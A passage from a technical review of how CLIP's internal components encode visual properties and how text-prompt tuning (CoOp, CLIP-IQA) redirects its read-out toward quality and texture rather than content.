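where $z_0$ is the starting value, $P$ is the projection into the shared space, $c_{l,h}$ is the projected contribution of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $m_l$ is that of the layer's MLP. The formula leaves out normalisation steps, which they handle separately.

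A class score is a dot product, so it splits into the same parts. Suppose a picture shows a duck in a forest, and CLIP has to choose between "waterbird" and "landbird". The heads that respond to shape might add 0.03 in favour of waterbird, while the heads that respond to the setting add 0.05 in favour of landbird, so CLIP wrongly chooses landbird. If we replace the setting heads' contributions with their averages over many pictures, and those averages favour neither class, CLIP chooses waterbird.

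This replacement, called mean-ablation, measures only what each part adds directly to the embedding. In an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the contributions of all the MLPs, and ImageNet accuracy fell only from 75.3 to 74.1 percent. Replacing those of every attention layer except the last four also made little difference, but replacing the last four as well reduced accuracy drastically. The earlier layers still matter, because the later ones work on what they produce.

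### Heads for colour, texture and letters

Each head's contribution lies in the same space as the text embeddings, so text can describe it. The method for this, TEXTSPAN, starts with 3,498 sentences and picks the one whose direction accounts for the most variation in a head's output across images. It removes that direction from the output and from the remaining sentences, and then repeats the search. These are some of the results for ViT-L/14:

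| Apparent role of the head | Two of its top descriptions |
|---|---|
| Colours | "Sepia-toned photograph", "Image with a red color" |
| Textures | "Image with quilted fabric patterns", "Artwork with pointillism technique" |
| Shapes | "A semicircular arch", "An oval" |
| Letters | "A photo with the letter V", "A photo with the letter F" |
| Counting | "Image with six subjects", "Image with four people" |
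| Geographical location | "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea", "Picture taken in Cyprus" |

All of these heads are in the last three layers, so colour and texture reach the embedding through late parts of the network, as shapes and places do. The letter head may help explain why written words are so influential, and *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) cites other work that found letter-reading heads in late layers.

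The labels can include only what the sentences mention, and many heads had no clear role. The textures in the table are ones that people name, such as quilting, rather than sensor noise or blocky compression errors. When Gandelsman and colleagues kept only 60 described directions per head and averaged out everything else, accuracy was still 72.8 percent. So most of what CLIP uses to recognise ImageNet classes lies in directions that text can describe. The discarded part could still contain traces of JPEG compression, because removing them might not affect this accuracy.

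Removing labelled heads can correct a known error. The Waterbirds dataset places photographs of water birds and land birds on backgrounds of water or land, and models tend to go wrong when bird and background don't match. Gandelsman and colleagues averaged out the heads they had labelled as responding to location. The table shows accuracy on the combination of bird and background where each model did worst:

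| Heads averaged out | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| 10 random heads, best of five trials | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Location heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

The 25-point improvement for ViT-L/14 is large, but random heads produced a 10-point improvement in their best trial, and the largest model improved by only 6 points. The labels are useful, but they don't isolate everything CLIP encodes about the background.

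In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) checked more broadly whether heads with clear labels matter. They took five descriptions for each head in the last four layers of six CLIP models and used three language models to judge whether all five fitted a single concept. Switching off the heads with five matching descriptions usually lowered accuracy more than switching off those with one or none. For OpenAI's ViT-B/16, switching off the first group lowered accuracy on a dataset of food pictures from 88.7 to 76.4 percent, while switching off the second lowered it to 87.4 percent.

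There were exceptions. A ViT-B/16 trained on LAION data lost more on CIFAR-10 from switching off the unclear heads than the clear ones. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 lost little either way on most datasets, and Madasu and colleagues suggest that larger models spread information across more heads. Yet *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) found that larger models' heads are generally easier to label, so a clearly labeled head isn't necessarily the only one carrying that information.

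Some attention heads make CLIP perform worse. In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025), switching off one head improved CLIP's average retrieval score by up to 1.2 percent.

### Which components lead to mistakes

A head can mix several kinds of information, so *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) looks for smaller components. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which learns to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The vector is the class token after the last layer, and the dictionary has 30,000 directions, with at most 64 active for any picture. The paper labels each direction with text based on the pictures that activate it most.

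To measure a component's effect on the output, they estimated how much the similarity $y$ between picture and text would fall if the component's activation $a_j$ were zero:

$$R_j=y-y\big|_{a_j=0}\approx a_j\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

The approximation needs only one backward pass to estimate the effects of all the components. To check it, Dreyer and colleagues deleted components in order of their estimated effect. The similarity fell faster than when they ranked components only by how well each matched the text.

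To find mistakes, they first measured how much each component normally contributes to a class's score on pictures of that class. They then looked for pictures of something else that CLIP matched confidently to the class, and flagged any component that contributed far more than normal. After inspecting the flagged components by hand, they counted more than 220 failure cases of four types:

| Type of failure | What goes wrong |
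|---|---|
| Words with several meanings | "Crane" matches both the bird and the machine |
| Compound nouns | A name such as "Egyptian cat" can match pictures that fit only part of it |
| Writing in the picture | Text in the image raises the score of a class that isn't there |
| Misleading visual correlations | Something that often accompanies the class raises its score |

They then compared text prompts with linear classifiers trained on the same image embeddings. Text prompts were better at ignoring misleading correlations, but worse at handling ambiguous names and writing in the images. This makes sense because a linear classifier learns from labelled pictures, so it can learn which kind of crane is meant, but it also learns coincidences in the dataset. Larger CLIP models had fewer problems, and longer prompts helped most with writing in the images.

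The test cases may exaggerate the contrast because each method faced some cases chosen for its weaknesses. Many came from searching for errors that CLIP makes with text prompts, and 50 of the misleading correlations were already known problems in ImageNet, the dataset that the linear classifiers were trained on.

None of the four types is about blur, noise or compression, but the search was unlikely to find those because its labels came from names of object classes. Dreyer and colleagues found a low-level cue in a medical test. They trained a linear classifier to recognise melanoma from the embeddings of a CLIP model for skin images, and it treated a red tint in the background as a sign of harmless skin. When they added red to the test pictures, accuracy fell from 80.5 to 59.9 percent on melanomas and rose from 68.1 to 82.8 percent on the other pictures.

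They then trained another linear classifier while randomly varying the embeddings along the direction for redness. With this classifier, adding red lowered performance on melanomas by about 5 points instead of 21. The image encoder had not changed, so a different classifier was enough to make the label depend less on the tint.

### Early, middle and late layers

Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output, so the final embedding cannot contain information about the image that the middle layers lack. It may contain less, and some properties may be easier to read with a probe at one depth than at another.

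The clearest measurements come from SigLIP-2. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) trained a linear probe on each layer to recognise ImageNet classes and measured how accurately the image could be reconstructed from that layer's features. From the first layer to the last, the probe's accuracy rose from 12.8 to 86.3 percent, while reconstruction quality fell from 29.6 to 20.9 decibels. This drop means the average squared pixel error grew about sevenfold. But pixel error combines every kind of detail, so it doesn't show how much information about compression or the camera survives.

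Detecting computer-generated pictures depends more on fine traces. In *Rethinking the Use of Vision Transformers for AI-Generated Image Detection*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a separate detector on every third layer of a frozen 24-layer CLIP ViT-L/14. Middle layers generally did better than the earliest or final ones, but the best layer was the 12th for pictures from one generator and the 18th for another. Detectors on different layers also tended to make different mistakes.

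A detector that combined all the layers reached an average precision of 98.2 percent across eight generators, compared with 90.4 percent for an earlier method that used the final features. Some of the gain may come from the newer detector's extra trainable parts. *Unraveling Hidden Representations* (2025) also found that the middle layers separated real from generated pictures best.

The traces must already be in the patch vectors at the earliest layers, since later layers respond to them. Results from the earliest layers are probably poor because the class token has not collected the traces yet.

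Individual neurons show a similar progression. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) gave text labels to neurons in the MLPs of CLIP and three other Vision Transformers. Colours were the largest category in the first layer and almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants in the late ones. In CLIP's late layers, about a quarter of the labelled neurons responded to activities, perhaps because captions often mention them.

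This seems to conflict with the finding of a colour head near CLIP's output, but the studies looked at different parts of different-sized models. A property can also remain in the embedding when no single neuron specialises in it. The late MLP neurons are a poor guide to the output anyway, because the MLPs contribute little to it directly. The early layers are not purely low-level either. Arias and colleagues found neurons in CLIP's shallower layers that responded both to a colour and to its written name, which earlier work had found only in deep layers.

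The slant of a surface, like the traces of generated pictures, is easier to recover from the middle layers than from those near the output. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) used probes on the image encoder of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers in words, to predict the slant of textured surfaces. The probes explained more than 90 percent of the variance in the middle and late-middle layers, but only 77 percent at layer 31, near the output. Three other models gave similar results.

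Middle layers therefore probably hold low-level and geometric information in a more readable form than the output does. Repeating the probes of Ramos and colleagues on every layer of one encoder would test this directly for compression and camera type. A text prompt can't access detail that only the middle layers hold.

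## How does tuning a text prompt work, and what does it change?

Even when the final image embedding contains the information a task needs, the words that make the best use of it can be hard to find. Zhou, Yang and colleagues found in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (2021) that adding "a" before the class name raised CLIP's accuracy by more than 5 points on Caltech101, a dataset of common objects. For properties such as JPEG quality, ordinary language may have no suitable words.

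Zhou and colleagues therefore stopped requiring the prompt to consist of words. Their method, CoOp (Context Optimization), learns the prompt from labelled pictures and is still the standard example of text prompt tuning.

### CoOp step by step

CLIP's text encoder splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of 512 numbers for each token. The vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so a written prompt can contain only those 49,152 vectors. CoOp keeps the vectors for the class name and replaces the surrounding words with vectors that can take any values:

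$$\text{prompt}_c=[V_1]\,[V_2]\,\dots\,[V_M]\,[\text{name}_c]$$

The vectors $V_1$ to $V_M$ are the context vectors. By default there are 16 of them and every class shares them, as if 16 invented words had taken the place of "a photo of a". They start as small random numbers, and training repeats five steps:

1. The text encoder turns each class's prompt into a class embedding $w_c$ of length one.
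2. The image encoder turns a training picture into its embedding $u$.
3. The softmax turns the similarities $u\cdot w_c$ into a probability $p_c$ for each class, just as in zero-shot classification.
4. The cross-entropy loss is $L=-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. It equals 0.11 if the model gives the correct class a probability of 90 percent, and 2.30 if it gives 10 percent.
5. Gradient descent moves the context vectors a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The weights of both encoders stay the same.

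For the last step, the computer has to work out how a change in the context vectors would affect the loss. Writing $V$ for all of them together, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial V}=\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{c}(p_c-y_c)\,J_c^{\top}u$$

Here $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $J_c$ describes how the embedding of class $c$ responds to small changes in the context. Suppose the model assigns a picture of a cat a probability of 0.6 for dog and 0.4 for cat. The factor $p_c-y_c$ is then 0.6 for dog and −0.6 for cat, so the step makes the picture less similar to the dog prompt and more similar to the cat prompt. As the probability for cat approaches 1, both factors approach zero and the picture stops influencing the prompt.

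The text encoder is frozen, but it strongly affects training because $J_c$ depends on its weights. CoOp can change the labels because the encoder processes the shared context and the class name together, so the same context vectors can move "orchid" and "daisy" in different directions. If the context instead added the same vector to every class embedding, it would hardly affect the labels, just as adding "corrupted by noise" to every class text hardly did.

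Zhou and colleagues compared CoOp with more direct ways of adapting CLIP, using 16 ImageNet pictures per class. Hand-written prompts were 58.2 percent accurate, and CoOp reached 63.0 percent. Adding a learned vector to the text encoder's output gave 60.9 percent. Fine-tuning the image encoder on so few pictures reduced accuracy to 18.3 percent. They concluded that gradients passing through the text encoder give CoOp more useful information.

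With 16 images per class, CoOp beat hand-written prompts by about 15 points on average across 11 datasets. It gained more than 45 points on EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images of different kinds of land, and more than 20 on DTD, a dataset of textures. Its gains on pets and food were small. CoOp therefore helped most where surface patterns distinguish the classes. This suggests that the image embeddings already contained information about these patterns, which the hand-written prompts used poorly.

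CoOp achieves this by training only 8,192 numbers, in 16 context vectors of 512 numbers each. In *Low-Rank Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models with Fixed-Token Bases*, Tonoy, Ghiasvand and colleagues (2026) show that it needs even fewer. They made each context vector a mixture of the same four vectors. When they froze random mixing weights and trained only the four vectors, accuracy averaged 88.9 percent, compared with 89.2 for ordinary CoOp. When they froze four random vectors and trained only the mixing weights, it averaged 78.1 percent. Adaptation therefore depends mostly on which vectors the context combines, and hardly at all on the exact mixture at each position.

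### A different direction through the same embeddings

Tuning a text prompt leaves the image encoder and its input unchanged, so every picture has the same embedding before and after. With two prompts, the softmax simplifies to

$$p(1\mid u)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-u\cdot(w_1-w_2)/\tau\right)}$$

The two prompts affect this probability only through their difference, the read-out direction $r=w_1-w_2$. If we rank pictures by how much better they fit the first prompt than the second, a picture with embedding $u$ comes above one with embedding $u'$ exactly when

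$$(u-u')\cdot r>0$$

Tuning can change $r$ but not $u-u'$. If two pictures have identical embeddings, the left-hand side is zero for every prompt, so tuning can't separate them.

A linear probe can choose any direction in this space, while a prompt is limited to directions the text encoder can produce. With enough labelled pictures, a probe could therefore make any distinction that a tuned pair of prompts can.

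Suppose someone wants to rank pictures by sharpness, using one prompt for sharp pictures and another for blurred ones. In this invented example, each embedding has three coordinates, for content, sharpness and everything else. The content coordinate is positive for dogs and negative for trucks.

| Picture | Embedding | Score with default direction (0.10, 0.05, 0) | Score with tuned direction (0, 0.4, 0) |
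|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp truck | (−0.8, 0.3, 0.52) | −0.065 | +0.12 |
| Blurred dog | (0.8, −0.3, 0.52) | +0.065 | −0.12 |

The hand-written prompts give the default direction, which weights content more heavily than sharpness. The truck scores $-0.8\times0.10+0.3\times0.05=-0.065$, so the blurred dog scores higher. At a temperature of 0.01, the model would classify the blurred dog as sharp with a probability above 99 percent. The tuned direction gives content no weight, so the truck scores higher, although neither embedding has changed.

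If the image encoder had discarded sharpness, both pictures would have a sharpness coordinate of zero, and the tuned direction would give both a score of zero. The default direction would still score the dog higher than the truck (0.08 versus −0.08), but only because of their content.

The example also shows how tuning can go wrong. The direction (−0.15, 0, 0) gives the same scores as the tuned one, +0.12 for the truck and −0.12 for the dog, but it depends only on content. If all the sharp training pictures showed trucks and all the blurred ones showed dogs, the loss would be the same for both directions. But a blurred truck at (−0.8, −0.3, 0.52) would score −0.12 along the sharpness direction and +0.12 along the content direction.

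Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Prompt Tuning for CLIP on the Pretrained Manifold* that real prompt tuning is prone to this problem. With only a few training pictures, a background or texture may be enough to separate the classes, and the tuned model may rely on it even though it won't separate them in other pictures. They propose keeping the tuned embeddings close to the original ones. Their method also adds learned prompts to the image encoder, so its results don't show the effect of tuning a text prompt alone.

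A prompt can also depend on the picture. *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022) introduces CoCoOp to address CoOp's weakness on classes outside its training set. In CoCoOp, a small network generates an extra context vector for each image. The read-out direction then varies from picture to picture, so a single $r$ no longer determines the ranking. The image embeddings stay the same.

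### How much the class name contributes

CoOp learns the context but leaves the class name alone. To find out how much the name can do without a sensible context, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Why Is Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models Robust to Noisy Labels?*, used random context vectors with no training. They repeated this 100 times for each of seven datasets. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, alongside their results for hand-written prompts and for CoOp with 16 training pictures per class:

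| Dataset | Number of classes | Random context | Hand-written prompt | Tuned context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects (Caltech101) | 100 | 59.7 | 86.3 | 90.7 |
| Pets | 37 | 40.9 | 85.8 | 87.9 |
| Food | 101 | 34.6 | 77.3 | 77.0 |
| Actions | 101 | 32.9 | 61.5 | 73.1 |
| Textures | 47 | 21.2 | 42.3 | 62.9 |
| Flowers | 102 | 14.9 | 66.1 | 91.7 |
| Aircraft | 100 | 3.4 | 17.3 | 27.1 |

Guessing would be right 1 to 3 percent of the time. Except on aircraft, random context did far better than that, so the text encoder can get a useful class embedding from the name even when meaningless vectors come before it. But a bad context still does a lot of harm. On pets, accuracy with random context was 45 points lower than with a hand-written prompt, and it varied across random contexts with a standard deviation of 11 points.

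The class name also limits what training can do to the read-out. Wu and colleagues tested this by giving half of the training pictures wrong labels. They compared CoOp with methods that can change the class embeddings more freely, always keeping the image encoder frozen:

| What training changes | Pets, correct labels | Pets, half wrong | Aircraft, correct labels | Aircraft, half wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
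| Shared context (CoOp) | 87.9 | 73.1 | 27.1 | 19.1 |
| Vectors for the class names | 85.0 | 53.2 | 30.8 | 17.6 |
| Context and class names | 85.4 | 50.5 | 32.3 | 16.8 |
| The whole text encoder | 84.4 | 41.2 | 35.3 | 17.4 |
| Linear classifier, starting from the text embeddings | 81.5 | 44.2 | 34.5 | 17.4 |
| Linear classifier, starting at random | 74.8 | 36.6 | 30.4 | 13.3 |

With half the pet labels wrong, CoOp lost about 15 points and every other method lost more than 30. A linear classifier can move each class's direction separately, so it can fit a beagle labelled "pug" by moving the direction for pugs. A shared context can't easily do this, because any change to it affects every class. Wu and colleagues also found that wrongly labelled pictures influenced the gradients less in prompt tuning than in training a linear classifier.

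Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, described CoOp as sensitive to wrong training labels and partly blamed such labels for its disappointing results on food images. The two findings are compatible, since CoOp can lose accuracy from wrong labels and still lose less than the alternatives.

The restriction hurts performance when the class names are uninformative. Aircraft classes have names such as "Cessna 172", which may give the text encoder little information about how the aircraft looks. With correct labels, all the less restricted methods did better than CoOp on aircraft, and training the whole text encoder did best. The image embeddings therefore supported finer distinctions than CoOp could make by tuning a shared context.

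### Shape and texture after tuning

Since a tuned prompt can turn the read-out towards different information, ordinary tuning might also change whether CLIP relies on shape or texture. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) measured this in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*. They adapted two CLIP models to ImageNet in four ways and then gave them the cue-conflict test. The table gives their shape bias:

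| Method | What it changes | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Nothing | 0.575 | 0.473 |
| CoOp | The context vectors | 0.549 | 0.472 |
| Tip-Adapter | Adds a comparison with labelled training pictures | 0.579 | 0.487 |
| Contrastive fine-tuning | The model's weights, using a loss that matches images with texts | 0.561 | 0.448 |
| Full fine-tuning | The image encoder's weights, using an ordinary classification loss | 0.401 | 0.345 |

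CoOp hardly changed the shape bias of ViT-B/16 and lowered that of ViT-B/32 by 0.026. That is about 23 fewer shape decisions per 900 pictures for which the model chooses either the shape or the texture class. Full fine-tuning lowered the shape bias of ViT-B/32 by 0.174, or about 157 fewer shape decisions per 900.

Tu and colleagues suggest that methods which preserve the link between image and text embeddings also preserve the shape bias. Their best evidence is contrastive fine-tuning, which used the same ImageNet training pictures as full fine-tuning and also changed the model's weights, yet reduced shape bias by only 0.014 and 0.025. The pictures therefore can't fully explain the large drop after full fine-tuning. The different training loss may explain it, but the two kinds of fine-tuning may also have changed the weights by different amounts, which the table doesn't rule out.

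The small change in CoOp's shape bias has a simpler explanation. Its image embeddings can't lose information about shape, because tuning changes only the read-out. Tu and colleagues trained the prompts for accuracy on ImageNet. In ordinary photographs shape and texture agree, so a prompt that uses either can lower the loss, and training did little to push the read-out toward one or the other. The result is therefore weak evidence of how far a prompt could shift shape bias if trained to do so.

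Shape bias can also miss some of the changes that tuning might make. If the model's answers switched from shape to texture on 50 pictures and from texture to shape on another 50, the score would stay the same.

Sketches provide another way to compare read-outs. Zhou and colleagues trained CoOp and a linear classifier on ImageNet photographs, and then tested them on sketches of the same 1,000 classes. These are the accuracies for ViT-B/16 in percent:

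| Read-out | Photographs | Sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | 66.7 | 46.2 |
| CoOp, 4 context vectors | 71.7 | 47.9 |
| Linear classifier | 65.9 | 34.8 |

The linear classifier, the hand-written prompt and CoOp all used the same frozen image encoder. The linear classifier was almost as accurate as the hand-written prompt on photographs, but 11 points worse on sketches. Sketches lack most of an object's colour and surface texture, so the linear classifier probably depended more on those details. CoOp also learned from photographs, but it was slightly more accurate on sketches than the hand-written prompt. This agrees with the wrong-label results, where the text encoder and the class names also kept the read-out from fitting accidental features of the training set.

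The comparison doesn't isolate texture, because sketches differ from photographs in other ways, such as having plain backgrounds. CoOp's advantage also depended on the number of context vectors. With 16 instead of 4, its accuracy on sketches was 46.7 percent, hardly better than the hand-written prompt's.

### Putting a learned prompt into words

Accuracy and shape bias measure a tuned prompt's effects but don't reveal what its vectors mean. To try to interpret the context vectors, Zhou and colleagues looked up the vocabulary word closest to each one. For pets, the words included "fluffy" and "paw", and for food they included "enjoyed". Most of the others had no obvious connection with the task, and the words made no sense when read together. Zhou and colleagues drew no firm conclusion, because a vector's nearest word may not share its meaning.

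A model that generates text can describe its own learned prompt. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) used such descriptions to write readable prompts that worked about as well as those from dedicated search methods. This approach doesn't work for CLIP, which can't generate text.

Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*, interpret the class embeddings that the text encoder outputs instead of the context vectors in its input. Their method, PromptSpLiCE, uses SpLiCE to rewrite each class embedding as a weighted sum of words before and after tuning, then compares the two sets of words.

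The dictionary consists of the 10,000 most common words in the captions of LAION-400M. CLIP's text embeddings all have a large component in common, which would hide the differences between words, so the method first subtracts the dictionary's average embedding from every vector and rescales the results to length one. Let $\tilde w$ be the class embedding after this step, and let the columns of $\tilde C$ be the word embeddings. The method then looks for a list of weights $a$, one per word:

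$$a^{*}=\underset{a\ge 0}{\arg\min}\;\frac{1}{2}\lVert\tilde C a-\tilde w\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert a\rVert_1$$

The first term is small when the weighted sum of words is close to the class embedding. The second adds up all the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. The constant $\lambda$ balances accuracy against brevity, and Kamiya and colleagues set it to 0.01. With that setting, reconstructing a learned prompt took about 450 words, and the cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed embeddings was 0.98.

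They applied this to CoOp on the same 11 datasets that Zhou and colleagues had used. The model was a CLIP ResNet-50, the context started as "A photo of a", and there were 16 training pictures per class. For each class, they ranked the words by weight and compared the ten highest before and after tuning. The table shows averages for some of the datasets:

| Dataset | Top-ten words that stayed in the top ten | Top-ten words that fell below rank 100 | Words that rose from below rank 100 into the top ten |
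|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 0.3 | 9.2 | 9.4 |
| Textures (DTD) | 0.8 | 8.3 | 8.5 |
| ImageNet | 1.9 | 6.2 | 6.9 |
| Cars | 2.5 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Pets | 3.1 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| All 11 datasets | 1.6 | 6.8 | 6.8 |

On average, only 1.6 of the original ten words remained after tuning. The change was largest on EuroSAT, which also had the largest gain in accuracy, at 60.3 points. That gain is larger than Zhou and colleagues reported, probably because they compared CoOp with "a centered satellite photo of", a much better baseline for this dataset than "A photo of a".

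The words themselves are harder to interpret than the counts:

| Class | Words that stayed high | Words that fell | Words that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual crop land | None among the examples | farmland, crops | defend, baseman |
| Lined texture | lines | lined, photo, rectangle | sauna, baseman, gilt |
| 2012 FIAT 500 Convertible | fiat, convertible | None among the examples | poles, typewriter |
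| Bench press | lifting, bench | press, pressing | fails, creates, rowing |
| Video store | dvd, store, cinema | shops, films | Less intuitive words |

"Baseman" is a baseball term unrelated to crop land, and it also rose for lined textures, so it probably doesn't describe anything specific to fields. The learned embedding may have moved in a direction that no word in the dictionary describes well, and "baseman" may be one of the words that help approximate it. Kamiya and colleagues note that a dictionary of common caption words may have few terms for satellite images, which could have contributed to the large change on EuroSAT.

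Kamiya and colleagues also compared the overall change in each dataset's word weights with its gain in accuracy. The correlation was 0.64, so larger changes tended to go with larger gains. They describe this finding as exploratory because there were only 11 datasets, one of which, EuroSAT, was an extreme case.

To explain why unexpected words might rise, they calculated how the loss would respond if training could adjust the word weights directly. Apart from a scaling factor, the effect of a word with direction $d_j$ on class $c$ is

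$$(p_c-y_c)\left[u\cdot d_j-(u\cdot w_c)(w_c\cdot d_j)\right]$$

In a two-dimensional example, the class embedding is $w_c=(1,0)$ and the picture embedding is $u=(0.6,0.8)$. For a word in the same direction as the class embedding, the bracket is $0.6-0.6\times1=0$. Adding more of this word would only lengthen the class embedding, which CLIP scales back to length one. For a word in the direction $(0,1)$, the bracket is $0.8$, so adding it would bring the class embedding closer to the picture. The loss therefore responds most to words that match the picture in ways the current prompt doesn't.

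This gives some intuition for why new words appear, but it doesn't explain why "farmland" falls below rank 100. CoOp also changes context vectors that all the classes share, rather than word weights, so it may be unable to make the change that would help one class most.

The prompt's meaning may also have changed less than the word rankings did. Many dictionary words have similar embeddings, so a small change in a class embedding can move weight from one word to another. This could be why "shops" fell while "store" stayed high in the video store example. The top ten words are also a small part of a list of about 450, and Kamiya and colleagues didn't measure how well those ten alone represent the embedding. They analysed only one model and one tuning method.

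Some of the change may not affect the predicted labels. If tuning moved every class embedding in a dataset by nearly the same vector, the word weights could change a great deal while the differences between classes stayed almost the same. Subtracting the average class embedding from each class embedding, both before and after tuning, and repeating the analysis would show how much of the change matters for classification. Decomposing the prompts from several training runs that differ only in random seed would also help, since words that appear in just one run are unlikely to explain the gain in accuracy.

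Kamiya and colleagues didn't alter the learned embeddings to test whether odd words such as "baseman" matter. One could remove the "baseman" component from the embedding for crop land and check whether the model becomes worse at recognising crop land. Without such a test, the odd words show that a prompt can work well without resembling a sensible description, but not what visual information it uses.

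## Can tuned text prompts make CLIP judge quality, defects and forgery instead of content?

Most tests of prompt tuning measure how well CLIP names what a picture shows, so a prompt that follows content does well. Content is a distraction when the task is to judge whether a photograph is sharp, a machine part is damaged or a portrait came from an image generator. A sharpness score, for example, should differ between sharp and blurred photos of a dog but be similar for equally sharp photos of a dog and a truck. These tasks test whether tuning can turn the read-out direction away from what CLIP's training favoured.

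### "Good photo." and "Bad photo."

Blind image quality assessment means predicting how people would rate a picture's quality without seeing an undamaged original. Wang, Chan and Loy (2022), in *Exploring CLIP for Assessing the Look and Feel of Images*, found that similarity to a single text such as "Good photo." agreed poorly with people's ratings. They blame ambiguous words, since "a rich image" could mean one full of detail or one about wealth. Their method, CLIP-IQA, adds a text with the opposite meaning and computes

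$$s=\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}}$$

where $s_1$ is the picture's cosine similarity to "Good photo." and $s_2$ its similarity to "Bad photo." This is the two-prompt softmax without the temperature, so only the difference between $s_1$ and $s_2$ matters.

Suppose a sharp street scene has similarities of 0.22 with the good text and 0.20 with the bad one, while a blurred portrait has 0.25 and 0.26. With the good text alone, the portrait ranks higher, perhaps because short texts about photos suit portraits. Subtracting the similarity with the bad text gives 0.02 for the street scene and −0.01 for the portrait, so the street scene ranks higher. Without a temperature, both scores would be close to 0.5. Dividing the similarities by a temperature of 0.01 would spread the scores to 0.88 and 0.27 without changing their order.

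Some of the 27 descriptions in Anis and colleagues' test may have been close to every picture. Ranking also avoids this problem. If "Bad photo." were slightly too close to every picture, all the scores would fall but the ranking would stay the same.

Wang and colleagues measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when a method orders pictures exactly as people do. They compared CLIP-IQA with BRISQUE, an older method that uses regression to turn hand-designed pixel statistics into a quality score, and with networks trained on people's ratings. The photographs in KonIQ-10k and LIVE-itW have flaws from real cameras, and those in SPAQ come from smartphones.

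| Method | KonIQ-10k | LIVE-itW | SPAQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRISQUE | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.484 |
| CLIP-IQA, untuned prompts | 0.695 | 0.612 | 0.738 |
| CLIP-IQA+, tuned prompts | 0.895 | 0.805 | 0.864 |
| KonCept512, trained network | 0.921 | 0.825 | 0.837 |
| MUSIQ, trained network | 0.924 | 0.793 | 0.873 |

Untuned CLIP judged quality about as well as BRISQUE on KonIQ-10k and better on the other two datasets, although it had not been trained to do so.

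For CLIP-IQA+, Wang and colleagues used CoOp to tune the two prompts, starting from "Good photo." and "Bad photo." and minimising the squared difference between the score and people's ratings. The image embeddings stayed the same, so the whole improvement came from the tuned prompts. The embeddings must therefore have held much more information about quality than could be extracted with the original prompts.

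All the training images came from KonIQ-10k, so the results on LIVE-itW and SPAQ also test whether the new direction works on other datasets. MUSIQ, which was also trained on KonIQ-10k, had a correlation 0.131 lower on LIVE-itW than on KonIQ-10k. CLIP-IQA+ had a drop of 0.090.

Results on TID2013 indicate that the tuned prompts respond to distortion. On other datasets, they could be predicting the ratings partly from content. If night scenes tend to be noisy, for example, a prompt that detects darkness would partly predict the ratings. This explanation is less likely for TID2013, which has about 3,000 distorted versions of only 25 originals. Each scene appears at many levels of quality, so recognising the scene helps little. The tuned prompts had a correlation of 0.632 with the ratings on this dataset, compared with 0.51 for the untuned prompts, 0.444 for BRISQUE and 0.578 for MUSIQ. However,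 they rank artificial distortions much less accurately than ordinary photographs.

Other prompt pairs measure single properties. Wang and colleagues altered the brightness, noise, colourfulness and sharpness of 200 pictures, and the scores from pairs such as "Sharp photo." and "Blurry photo." changed accordingly. Less common photographic terms, such as "long exposure", worked poorly.

### Wording and picture size

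The untuned result depends heavily on the words. In the following comparison, only the two texts changed:

| Prompt pair | Rank correlation on KonIQ-10k |
|---|---|
| "Good photo." / "Bad photo." | 0.695 |
| "High definition photo." / "Low definition photo." | 0.592 |
| "High quality photo." / "Low quality photo." | 0.537 |
| "There is good in the photo." / "There is bad in the photo." | 0.214 |
| "A photo of good." / "A photo of bad." | 0.116 |

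The last two pairs are odd English, and "good" in them names something in the picture instead of describing the photograph. But "high quality" describes the task more precisely than "good", and it still lowered the correlation by 0.158. So a failure with one wording is poor evidence that CLIP's embeddings lack the information.

The size of the input matters as well. CLIP normally takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, and shrinking or cropping a photograph can hide its flaws or add new ones. The size is fixed because of the positional embeddings, learned vectors that tell the network where each part of the picture is. To accept pictures of any size, one can either stretch the grid of positional embeddings by interpolation or remove it. Wang and colleagues tried both on two image encoders:

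| Positional embeddings | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.383 | 0.416 |
| Interpolated | 0.682 | 0.634 |
| Removed | 0.695 | 0.391 |

These are again rank correlations on KonIQ-10k. Most of the benefit for ResNet-50 came from no longer needing a fixed input size, since interpolating the positional embeddings raised its correlation by 0.299 and removing them added only 0.013. Removing them harmed the Vision Transformer, which uses positional information from its early layers onwards. The ResNet uses it only near the output, so Wang and colleagues chose the ResNet without positional embeddings.

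This change affects the image embeddings, so the 0.695 isn't due to the prompt wording alone. Allowing variable input sizes raised the correlation more than tuning the prompts did on KonIQ-10k, while tuning contributed more on LIVE-itW. The comparison between tuned and untuned prompts is still fair because both used the same modified encoder.

### Changing the weights instead

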